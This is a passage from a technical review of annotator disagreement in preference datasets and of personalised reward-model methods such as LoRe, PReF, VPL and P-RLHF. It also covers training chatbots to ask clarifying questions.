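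Another measure of agreement is weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, which made annotators appear to agree more than they did.

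To find out why people disagreed, three of the researchers read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and marked every cause that seemed to apply. The table shows the most common causes.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
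| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang et al. conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. More than 75% involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. This is good evidence that the disputed answers differed in ways reasonable people might care about. But they inferred the causes by reading the answers, and did not ask annotators to choose again. An annotator who picked the shorter answer may always like short answers, or may have been in a hurry that day.

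Annotators can also disagree because a request is unclear, even when they share the same tastes. If someone asks a chatbot to "pretend" to be a database server, annotators may disagree about whether the person wants a description or a simulation. A clearer request could settle this without any record of the person's past preferences.

### How often people disagree with themselves

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions even when they have no settled opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse found in a 1964 study that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference datasets have the same problem, and they looked for evidence in two of them.

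One was PRISM, which is unrelated to the training method of the same name. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes how 1,500 participants from many countries filled in a survey about themselves and then rated chatbots' answers, often on controversial subjects. A code links each rating to the participant's profile. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average difference in these cases was 35 points. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions.

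Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the participant probably had no real preference. In another 14, they thought the participant had formed a view on the spot, with a different consideration coming to mind each time. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem either balanced or evasive. The team selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often.

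The paper's estimates of how often this happens are hard to interpret. In its main figure for PRISM, scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 closely matched pairs (20%). An appendix gives 55%, based on almost 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. Those pairs may include different answers to the same prompt, which a consistent person could score differently.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, provides a clearer test. In it, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. These large differences occurred 5% of the time for one pair and 24% for another, so a person's consistency can vary from question to question.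 Three pairs are too few to estimate a general rate, and some raters may have seen a real difference between requests that the researchers considered equivalent.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

In a simulation by Ghafouri and colleagues, removing the less consistent half of raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. For each request, they repeatedly drew five raters, either from the full pool or from the more consistent half, and took a majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as "harmful".

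The simulation measured each rater's consistency by comparing how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied in random groups of that person's ratings. It did not ask people to rate anything twice. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from dangerous ones within a theme might therefore count as inconsistent, because their ratings would also vary. Most raters' ratings varied less within themes than chance would predict, which suggests that they contained real opinions.

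The appendix also reports that keeping only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 requests, while keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some verdicts are therefore so close that almost any selection of raters could change them, especially with only five votes.

The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent half therefore makes the dataset stricter as well as less noisy, and a developer who meant to filter out carelessness might also filter out a more permissive point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves a reward model.

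Repeating questions also doesn't distinguish differences in taste from differences in how annotators interpret the instructions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, so their disagreement looks like a lasting difference in taste, even though clearer instructions could remove it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria.

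No study described here measures what share of ordinary disagreement comes from lasting taste. Zhang et al. show that plausible differences of taste are common, and Ghafouri et al. show that some choices are unstable. To measure how much each contributes, researchers would need repeated choices from many people on ordinary prompts.

### Few comparisons from each person

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset designed partly to support research on personalisation. Annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four answers at each turn of a conversation. The table compares the dataset with PRISM and HH-RLHF.

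| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Shows who made each choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Nineteen comparisons are too few to reliably distinguish a mild preference from indifference, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the two answers in every comparison differ by one unit in a single feature, such as length, and the person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. After m comparisons, the standard error of the person's estimated weight for that feature is at least about 2/√m, which is 0.46 for 19 comparisons and 0.24 for 67. Choosing the longer answer 60% of the time corresponds to a weight of 0.41, which is less than the standard error for 19 comparisons. Nineteen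 comparisons could reveal a very strong preference, such as choosing the longer answer 90% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 2.2.

Real answers differ in many features at once. If 67 comparisons were spread evenly over ten features, the standard error of each feature's weight would be about 0.77. Methods that share data between people can reduce the number of comparisons needed from each person, but only to the extent that people resemble one another.

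Repeats would use up part of this small supply. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per annotator, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't answer from memory. In a large annotation project this might add only 5% to the cost. But a typical PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons, and would have had to make nearly all of them twice.

### Missing identities and similar candidates

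HH-RLHF doesn't record which annotator made which choice, so the public data can't be used to work out what any of its 115 annotators preferred. Developers can easily avoid this problem by storing an anonymous annotator code with each label, as PRISM and Community Alignment do. But PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, which makes it hard to separate differences between people from differences between the questions they asked. Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts shared by several annotators, so their choices can be compared directly.

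Even many choices from a known person reveal little if the candidate answers are too similar. If a chatbot offers four light laptops, a buyer who needs a powerful one can't show that by choosing among them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this with a survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among answers that reflected different values. People's choices varied widely in every country, but the answers that 21 language models gave in English to the same prompts covered the values of only 41% of people.

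Models that answer alike also produce similar candidates. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer reflecting traditional or religious values. When they asked the model for four answers with diverse values, this rose to 60%. The share of sets with an answer emphasising economic or physical security rose from 30% to 53%.

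The choice of candidates had a large effect on training. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used PRISM's prompts and had an AI judge pick whichever answer better matched a chosen value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary candidates, including PRISM's original answers from 21 models, beat the untuned model only slightly more often than chance. Models fine-tuned on the varied candidates won about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge chose the training labels and graded the results, so people may not notice as large an improvement. But the results still show that a training method can't learn a preference if the candidates give people no chance to express it.

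### Annotators with different needs from users

Researchers can make annotators more representative, but only on traits they measure. PRISM includes samples that match the US and UK populations, and Community Alignment has subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. But two people of the same age, gender and ethnicity may still need different laptops, and a dataset could match a country's population and contain almost nobody who compiles large programs.

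Annotators also judge many answers they will never use. Someone who doesn't need a laptop can say which recommendation sounds better, but not which one would suit them in daily use. Community Alignment reduces this problem by having annotators write many of the prompts themselves. But they write these for a paid task, so the prompts may not be what they would ask in their own time.

### Needs that change with the task

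The calculations above treat a person's weights as fixed, but people want different things on different occasions. The same person may need a powerful laptop for work and a light one for travel, or want a short answer to a factual question and a long explanation of a medical result. A reward model given a person's identity but not their purpose would average over that person's tasks, much as an ordinary reward model averages over people.

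Changing needs also make the repeat test harder to interpret. Someone who prefers the short answer on Monday and the long one on Friday may be choosing at random, or may have had less time on Monday. In the second case, the purpose of the request is hidden context, even though the developer knows who made both choices. Learning separate weights for each kind of task would address this, but it would split an already small set of comparisons. PRISM's median of 19 comparisons comes from six conversations, so a typical participant made only about three in each.

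### No external check on a personal answer

A program can test whether code works, and a second annotator can help check a judgment about general quality, but neither can establish that a recommendation suits one buyer. Other people who disagree with it might just have different needs. The buyer can judge the recommendation, but may not discover until months later that the product's battery is too small, and a rating given straight after the conversation would miss this.

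The usual substitute is to hold back some of a person's choices and test whether the reward model predicts them. With five held-back choices and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 20 points, which is far too imprecise to show whether a personalised reward model works better for that person than the pooled one. Averaging over thousands of people gives a precise result, but that average can rise while some people's answers get worse.

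The highest achievable accuracy is also unknown unless people answer some questions twice, so a score of 60% could be that maximum or mean that the reward model has learned nothing about individuals.

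## Reward models that adapt to each person

A personalised reward model takes information about the person as well as the prompt and the answer, so it can give the same answer different scores for different people. Training a separate reward model for each person would need far more choices between answers than most people ever make. Most designs therefore use everybody's choices to learn which features of an answer matter, and each person's choices only to learn how much those features matter to them.

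### User weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the reward that person u gets from answer y to prompt x as

r_u(x, y) = w₁ · φ₁(x, y) + w₂ · φ₂(x, y) + … + w_d · φ_d(x, y)

Here w₁ to w_d are the person's user weights. Each φ is the answer's score on one feature, and that score is the same for everyone. A negative weight means the person dislikes the feature.

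The earlier laptop example fits this formula with two features, lightness and power. The light machine scores 10 for lightness and 0 for power, the powerful machine scores 0 and 10, and the compromise scores 7 for both. Majority buyers have a weight of 1 for lightness and 0 for power, and minority buyers have the reverse. A buyer who cares equally about both has a weight of 0.5 for each, so the compromise is worth 7 to them and the other two machines are worth 5 each. The reward model can serve this buyer even if nobody like them supplied training data, because only the weights are new.

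Choices still follow the Bradley–Terry model, with r_u in place of the shared reward. Once the features are fixed, finding a new person's weights is a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. It has only d unknowns, and its loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

### How much a few choices reveal

Suppose 40% of laptop buyers want power, 60% want a light machine, and buyers in both groups choose the laptop that matches what they want 90% of the time. A new buyer picks the powerful laptop. Buyers who want power and pick the powerful laptop are 36% of the total (0.4 × 0.9), while buyers who want a light machine but pick the powerful one are 6% (0.6 × 0.1). The chance that the new buyer wants power is therefore 0.36/0.42, or about 86%.

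If the buyer picks the powerful machine again, the chance rises to 98%. Each pick of the powerful machine multiplies the odds by nine, from 2:3 to 6:1 and then to 54:1. Each pick of the light machine divides them by nine, so picking it next would bring the chance back to 86%.

Two choices are enough here because buyers differ in only one way and the developer already knows what the two types are. If buyers differed in ten independent yes-or-no needs, there would be 1,024 types. A choice between two answers can at best halve the number of remaining types, so identifying a buyer's type would take at least ten choices. If all types are equally common and people choose against their type 10% of the time, the information-theoretic minimum rises to about 19.

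Real choices are usually less informative than that. If the powerful laptop also has the larger screen, a buyer who picks it may want either feature. Repeating the comparison would not show which. The developer needs another pair of laptops that differ in power but not in screen size, or the reverse.

### Learning features and weights together

Developers rarely know in advance which features matter. Barreto and colleagues replace a reward model's final layer with one that returns d feature scores instead of a single reward. Training adjusts the features and every annotator's weights together to predict the recorded choices. The only extra data it needs is a code identifying the annotator who made each choice. For a new person, the developer freezes the features and fits only that person's weights.

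The team tested this with simulated people on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 61,000 training pairs of answers. Each person liked or disliked each of 13 features, such as length or the number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible combinations of tastes. The reward model had to learn its own features without being given these 13. After ten choices from each of 500 new simulated people, a version with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of their preferences.

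Refitting only the final layer of an ordinary reward model on the same ten choices did not improve on the unadapted model. Features learned from pooled choices apparently did not capture the differences between people. A developer may therefore need to keep annotators' choices separate from the start, rather than personalise the reward model after training it.

Barreto and colleagues also derived an upper bound on how much worse a reward model can perform on new people than in training. With a fixed number of annotators, collecting more choices from each one can't reduce this bound to zero. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is lowest when each choice comes from a different annotator. This favours recruiting many people, but it doesn't mean that one choice from each is enough to learn their weights.

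A more realistic test used publicly available reward models to simulate users, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on the PersonalLLM dataset. The team trained on all but one simulated user, then used 50 choices to adapt to the one left out. The adapted model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. But the test included only pairs on which at least three simulated users disagreed with the majority, so it shows the benefit where disagreement is common.

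### Borrowing from recommender systems

Two other teams developed the same formula at about the same time, starting from a method that recommender systems use to predict a person's missing ratings. Suppose a table has a row for each person, a column for each answer, and a value in every cell. If people differ in only a few ways, the table is "low-rank", which means the developer can rebuild it from a short list of weights for each person and a short list of features for each answer.

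*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts with the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes just before its final score. It trains a small layer to turn these into a few scores shared across people. Each person's reward is a weighted average of those scores, with no negative weights. For a new person, the method learns only the weights.

The table shows how accurately the pooled and personalised reward models predicted new people's choices.

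| Dataset | New people | Choices used per new person | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied group | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit TL;DR summaries | 20 real annotators | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM conversations | 643 real participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The models had first trained on choices from similar numbers of other people, who each supplied 45 for PersonalLLM, 100 for TL;DR and about four for PRISM. When Bose and colleagues raised the number of choices per person for TL;DR to 150, the pooled model's accuracy on new annotators rose to 64.3% and LoRe's to 66.7%. The gain from personalisation fell from 6.2 points to 2.4, which suggests that much of the original gap came from the pooled model having too little training data.

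The ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for about four choices per person, because by the calculation in the previous section, so few choices can reveal only very strong preferences. Scoring each person with someone else's weights would show how much of the gain comes from personalisation. The PersonalLLM result depends on the set-up, since *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports 90.4% for a pooled model and 89.0% for LoRe on the same kind of simulated users.

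### Choosing which questions to ask

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula in a method called PReF, which also selects the questions to ask each new person. After each choice, PReF finds the direction in the space of weights that is still most uncertain and generates two answers that differ mainly in that direction. If a buyer's choices have shown how much they value power but not how much they value screen size, the next two laptops should differ in screen size. In simulations, 15 selected questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

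Learning features and weights together can make training unstable. Doubling every feature score and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data can't determine a unique solution. PReF starts training from the main patterns in the table of recorded choices and penalises large weights. Both steps made results more consistent from run to run.

The method needs several people to judge the same pairs, which the original PRISM data lack. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models play the participants and generate 50 judgments per prompt. With 40 choices from each new person, using more than six features improved results little. Extra features can describe people more precisely, but the developer must then estimate more weights.

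The main training data came from 84 simulated users, who each had two traits, such as a liking for short or formal answers, and made 100 choices. The team then tested the learned features on 28 real volunteers, who each made 30 choices. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15. In the other 15, volunteers chose between an answer from GPT-4o and a version of it adapted to their weights, and preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

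This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the people whose preferences PReF learned also judged the results. But the study compared adapted answers with GPT-4o's ordinary answers, not with answers adapted to a different volunteer. Some of the gain could therefore come from changes that almost everyone liked.

### Inferring a profile from past choices

LoRe and PReF fit a new person's weights by optimisation. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) instead train an encoder, a network that estimates a hidden profile, z, from several of a person's choices. The reward model takes z as an extra input. For a new person, the developer runs the encoder on their choices without further training.

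The method, known as VPL, treats the profile as uncertain, so the encoder returns a probability distribution q over possible values of z. Training maximises

E[log P(choice | z)] − KL(q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards profiles that predict the person's choices. The second penalises profiles that are far from a standard distribution, p(z), which the developer sets before seeing any choices. The KL divergence here compares two distributions over profiles, not two language models.

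VPL's language experiments used only simulated users. In one dataset, two users ranked four kinds of pet and disagreed only about the middle two. On the pairs they disagreed about, a pooled reward model based on GPT-2 was 63% accurate and VPL was 100% accurate. Other tests used UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness to create users who each cared about one quality. Accuracy rose from 50% with the pooled model to 75% with VPL when there were two such users, and from 53% to 61% when there were four. The team had removed pairs on which all the users agreed, so a pooled model had little chance of doing well.

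VPL tolerates some inconsistent answers. It still beat the pooled model when Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of the choices the encoder read. When they reversed half, the choices contained no information about the person, and VPL only matched the pooled model.

Comparisons also don't determine the scale of each person's rewards, so training a policy for many profiles can give some profiles far more influence than others. Poddar and colleagues solve this by replacing the raw reward with the average probability that the person would prefer the answer to an alternative. This average is the Borda count again, calculated within one person's preferences instead of across a population.

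A more serious failure is that the reward model can learn to ignore z and predict much the same reward for everybody. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, observed this collapse in simulated control tasks and cite earlier evidence of it in language models. The encoder may also make poor use of extra choices. In tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, answers personalised with VPL beat ordinary answers 80% of the time after both ten and 20 choices, while PReF's win rate rose from 83% to 85%.

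### Storing the person inside the language model

A developer can also leave out the separate reward model. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give each person a learned embedding, which is placed before the prompt like a few extra words. They train the embeddings and the language model together using a version of DPO. Each embedding is either a generic embedding plus a personal adjustment or a blend of a limited number of shared embeddings.

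P-RLHF also trains on every choice a second time with the generic embedding, so the model learns how to answer new users. This matters because P-RLHF has no quick way to learn a new person's embedding. A new user who provides no written information gets the generic embedding, and the answers they receive are much like those from ordinary DPO.

In a controlled test, Li and colleagues took ten annotators from the TL;DR summarisation data and changed their choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. The team counted this as correct, because an empty text best satisfies a rule that always favours the shorter text. A real person who likes short summaries would find an empty one useless. A personal reward can therefore be over-optimised too, when training goes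 beyond the range of answers that the person compared.

Another test used six simulated users with opposing tastes, such as preferring friendly or unfriendly answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, P-RLHF beat ordinary DPO about 91% of the time. It also beat the untuned model 70% of the time when that model's prompt described the user's taste.

The team also trained on data from PRISM's real participants, but GPT-4o judged the results by simulating those participants. On 76 examples from 20 people, P-RLHF had win rates of 62% to 66% against ordinary DPO, which received the same written information about each person. A tie counted as a win for both sides, so a rate above 50% does not by itself show an advantage.

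### Preferences as positions in space

Some preferences have a best value in the middle. A buyer whose ideal screen measures 14 inches prefers a 13-inch laptop to a 16-inch one, and a 14-inch laptop to both. A single weight on screen size can't represent this, because it always ranks the largest or the smallest screen first.

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, handle such cases with an idea from psychology called the ideal point model. They place answers and people in the same space and assume that a person prefers the closer answer. If the answers are at a and b and the person's ideal point is at z, the lead of a over b is

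‖b − z‖² − ‖a − z‖² = 2z · (a − b) + ‖b‖² − ‖a‖²

where ‖ ‖ denotes the length of a vector. The first term on the right is a weighted sum of differences between the answers, with the coordinates of z as the weights. The other terms are the same for everyone. The ideal point model is therefore closely related to the user-weights formula, with an added shared feature that makes middle values possible.

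PAL makes each person's ideal point a weighted average of several prototypes, which represent typical kinds of people. It can learn a new person's preferences from few choices because it only has to estimate one weight per prototype. More prototypes allow finer distinctions but require more choices from each new person.

PAL worked best when Chen and colleagues had built the differences between users into the data. In one dataset, simulated users had interests such as art or mathematics and said whether they agreed with statements. With up to 1,000 questions per user, accuracy rose towards 100% as the number of prototypes approached the true number of groups. In another dataset, the researchers added colour filters to pairs of images to create two groups with different tastes. PAL was 95% accurate, compared with 75% for a pooled model.

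With the real TL;DR annotators, using five prototypes instead of one raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 59.7%. Chen and colleagues point out that the dataset's creators gave annotators strict instructions and kept only those who agreed with the creators well enough, which may have removed most differences in taste. Bose and colleagues later found a larger benefit in the same data, using inputs from a large reward model instead of a small sentence encoder. The measured gain therefore depends on the method's inputs as well as on how much people differ.

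### Reading past choices as text

A simpler approach is to put a person's past choices into a language model's prompt and ask it which new answer that person would prefer. This requires no retraining, and the model can use its general knowledge of people. Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten choices from each simulated user, and both models predicted new choices no better than chance.

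That result may not apply to ordinary preferences or to current models. The simulated users had arbitrary combinations of tastes, such as liking or disliking adverbs, which are hard to spot in ten examples. A preference for short answers should be easier to recognise. Other methods give the language model more help. FSPO uses data from synthetic users to train it to use a few choices as examples, while SynthesizeMe first turns the choices into a written description of the person.

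### Experts that can be recombined

Fixed user weights can't represent needs that change with the task. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, study reward models whose weights change with the prompt. These contain several small scoring units, called experts, and a router that decides how much each expert counts:

r(x, y) = g₁(x) · r₁(x, y) + … + g_K(x) · r_K(x, y)

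Here r_k is the score from expert k, and g_k(x) is the share the router gives that expert for prompt x. Ordinary training tends to produce experts that behave almost identically and a router that uses them about equally. Changing the router then has little effect, because every mixture gives nearly the same reward.

Wang and colleagues add three terms to the training loss to encourage the router to use few experts for each prompt, to use all the experts about equally across prompts, and to avoid experts whose scores rise and fall together. This training needs no information about who made each choice. To personalise the reward model afterwards, the developer freezes the experts and updates only the router.

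The main test used a dataset in which the better answer depends on a stated criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour. Each of seven criteria stood in for a person's taste. With 50 choices per criterion, the specialised experts' accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while the same update improved an ordinary expert model by 9.6 points to 53.5%. With five choices, the specialised experts gained about 14 points.

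The gain was much smaller for PersonalLLM's simulated users, who mix several tastes. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points with specialised experts and fell by 0.7 points with ordinary ones. Specialisation also slightly reduced accuracy on general preferences, from 84.8% to 83.8% in one test. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come when a person's taste differs sharply from the general one.

### Learning from anonymous feedback

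Kalra and colleagues also learn shared features without knowing who made each choice. They represent each option as an embedding and subtract the rejected option's embedding from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions in which these differences vary. Each direction, and its opposite, becomes a possible preference. A new person's choices determine how much weight each direction gets.

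This method does not overcome the limits on anonymous comparisons described in the previous section. Reversing a choice only changes the sign of the difference between the two options, and principal component analysis finds the same directions whatever the signs, apart from their effect on the average. If opposing groups balance out, the method learns how the options differ but not what mix of preferences people have. It can still serve a new person because it learns their weights from choices known to be theirs.

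The experiments used simulated robots and vehicles, not chatbots. In a kitchen simulation, each user wanted a robot arm to do one task, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. The table shows how well the anonymous method predicted users' choices, and how often a robot trained on the resulting reward did the right task. The last column gives the success rate for a version whose training data identified who made each choice.

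| Possible tasks | Accuracy, anonymous | Success, anonymous | Success, annotators known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 33% | 83% |
| 3 | 83% | 24% | 80% |
| 4 | 72% | 5% | 66% |

Accuracy fell as the number of possible needs grew, which fits the earlier calculation. Success fell much further, so a reward model that predicts most choices correctly can still produce a poor policy. The task may be part of the problem, since a robot must make a long series of movements, while a chatbot can start from answers that are already fluent.

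### Turning a personal reward into an answer

The simplest way to use a personal reward model is to generate several answers and give the person the one it scores highest. Barreto and colleagues did this with up to 40 answers per prompt from two Gemma models. The personalised reward model's selections beat the pooled model's more often as the number of candidates grew. One language model can serve everyone this way, but generating 40 answers takes about 40 times as much computation as generating one.

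Selection also rarely helps when the language model hardly ever produces a suitable answer. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, preference tuning left the model with about a 0.4% chance of recommending the powerful laptop, so that recommendation would appear among 40 samples only about 15% of the time. Even with a perfect personal reward, there would usually be no suitable answer to select. Sampling from the model as it was before preference tuning, or asking it for several different recommendations, would make a suitable answer more likely to appear.

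Guided decoding applies the reward while the model is writing. At each step, a second model estimates how much reward each possible next word would eventually lead to, and the system makes the promising words more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues used this approach for PRISM with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. User weights make the approach practical because, for a fixed language model, the expected reward is the weighted sum of the expected feature scores. The developer can estimate each feature's expected score once and combine the estimates differently for each person.

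Another option is to train one policy for each shared feature and mix them. If the weights add up to one, as they do in LoRe, the best policy for a person is

π_u(y) ∝ π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂ · … · π_d(y)^w_d

where π_j is the best policy for feature j alone. This follows from the formula for the best policy in the section on small majorities, because multiplying the policies adds up their weighted rewards. Bose and colleagues point to earlier methods that use a fixed set of models to serve any mix of weights. The formula applies to complete answers, though, so mixing the policies one word at a time only approximates it.

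A conditioned policy takes the person's profile as an input and writes a suitable answer directly. P-RLHF works this way, and Poddar and colleagues trained similar policies for simulated robots. Generating an answer this way takes little more compute than usual, but the developer must train the language model to use the profiles.

A developer can also train a new policy on one adapted reward, though doing this for every user would be expensive. Wang, Mu and colleagues tried it for two criteria. When the goal was creativity, the new policy's answers won 53.0% of comparisons against those from a policy trained on the unadapted reward, and lost 45.5%. For scientific rigour, the figures were 52.0% and 44.5%. The improvement in creativity was small, given that adaptation had raised the reward model's accuracy on that kind of criterion by more than 30 points.

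The people in an old dataset can't judge newly written answers, so most of these studies use a language model to judge on their behalf. Bose and colleagues warn that these models tend to favour majority tastes, because they are usually trained as if one ranking of answers suited everyone.

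## Asking users what they need, and remembering it

The right answer to "Which laptop should I buy?" depends on what the user needs, which the question leaves out. Even a perfect reward model could not identify the right laptop from the question alone. The chatbot has to get the missing information from the user, either by asking for it or by using a record of what the user said before.

In the earlier laptop example, the best single recommendation is the compromise, which is worth 7 points to every buyer, while the right machine is worth 10. A question that reliably reveals the buyer's need therefore gains 3 points, and is worth asking if the inconvenience of answering it takes away less than 3.

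The gain is smaller if buyers' answers are unreliable. If the answers indicate the right machine 90% of the time, following them scores 9 points on average, so asking gains 2 points. At 70%, the gain is about 0.4. Because most buyers want a light machine, a buyer who answers "power" then has only a 61% chance of needing it, and the chatbot should still recommend the compromise. Asking also gains nothing if the prompt already makes clear which machine the buyer needs.

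### Why comparisons of single replies favour an answer

Annotators usually compare two candidates for the chatbot's next reply. If one recommends a laptop and the other asks what the user needs one for, only the first contains advice. The benefit of the question comes a turn later, after the annotator has chosen. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that this leads annotators to prefer a complete answer even when it rests on a guess.

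Showing annotators the later turn would help, but pooling their choices could still favour the guess. Suppose each laptop buyer compares an immediate recommendation of the light machine with a question that leads to the right machine. The 60% who want a light machine get it either way, so they prefer the immediate answer because it saves them time. They outvote the other buyers, even though the question is worth 10 points to each of those buyers. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each reply on the share of users who end up with the right answer, which here is 60% for the recommendation and 100% for the question.

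In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured how preference tuning affects such questions. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and persuasion. Wherever the human expert had spoken, a language model wrote a message from the same conversation history. The team counted "grounding acts", the clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements that help people establish that they understand each other. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the experts' to contain one. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked a clarifying question in about 3% of messages and GPT-3.5 never did.

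To look for the cause, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and tested it at ten points during instruction tuning and ten during DPO. Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. The longer DPO went on, the less the model's grounding acts matched the places where people used them. For clarifying questions, the correlation between the amount of DPO training and this match was −0.78. The mismatch was in when the model asked, as it did not ask clearly fewer clarifying questions after DPO than before. In a separate set of Llama models trained on human feedback, grounding acts did become rarer, by an average of 12% after DPO and 7% after reinforcement learning.

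The Mistral model's DPO data came from UltraFeedback, where 13.8% of preferred answers and 18.4% of rejected ones contained a question. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because an AI model supplied the preferences and the count included every kind of question.

When instructed to ask more questions, GPT-3.5 asked follow-ups in 42% of its emotional-support messages, well above the human rate of 28%, but the timing of its questions still matched people's poorly.

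### Judging a question by the next turn

Zhang and colleagues trained models on labels that take the later turn into account. They used factual questions from Google searches, many of which have several correct answers depending on what the person meant. A question about football, for example, may be about either of two sports. For each possible answer, they created a simulated user who wanted that answer. A language model proposed clarifying questions, the simulated users replied, and a second model answered each user. A clarifying question scored higher when more users got the answer they wanted. If it tied with a direct answer, they preferred the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

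The team compared this method with simpler ones on three small models. The scores below are F1 scores, which are high only if the model gives most of the wanted answers and few wrong ones.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| To answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| To ask, from examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, then DPO with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
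| The same, then DPO with labels from the later turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The ordinary reward model, trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies, helped Llama 2 somewhat but made little difference to the other two models. Labels from the later turn improved all three.

Some of this gain may come from the simulation. On questions with only one answer, where the user's meaning was not in doubt, Llama 3's score still rose from 31.2 with direct answers to 42.9 with the new method. The simulated users knew the answer they wanted, so their replies may have contained hints, even though the team discarded those that gave the answer away.

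Learning when to ask proved harder than learning what to ask. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that could either ask or answer. The Llama 2 version asked about 56% of the time and scored 24.3. Asking equally often but at random scored 23.4, so learning when to ask added only 0.9 points.

### Rewards for whole conversations

Many requests need more than one exchange. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply m by the expected quality of the whole conversation that follows from it:

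reward(m) = E[R(conversation so far, m, later turns)]

R is the sum of a score for success at the user's task and a rating of how engaging the conversation is, minus a penalty for length. A question about laptops scores nothing for task success on its own, but gets credit if the simulated conversation leads to the right recommendation. The length penalty discourages a chatbot from asking questions indefinitely.

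Wu and colleagues estimated the reward by having GPT-4o-mini play the user and continue the conversation, usually for two more turns. In one of their examples, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply makes several choices the user didn't ask for, such as deleting common words, while the other first asks what the user wants. The first reply scored higher on immediate helpfulness, but the second scored clearly higher when the reward covered the whole conversation.

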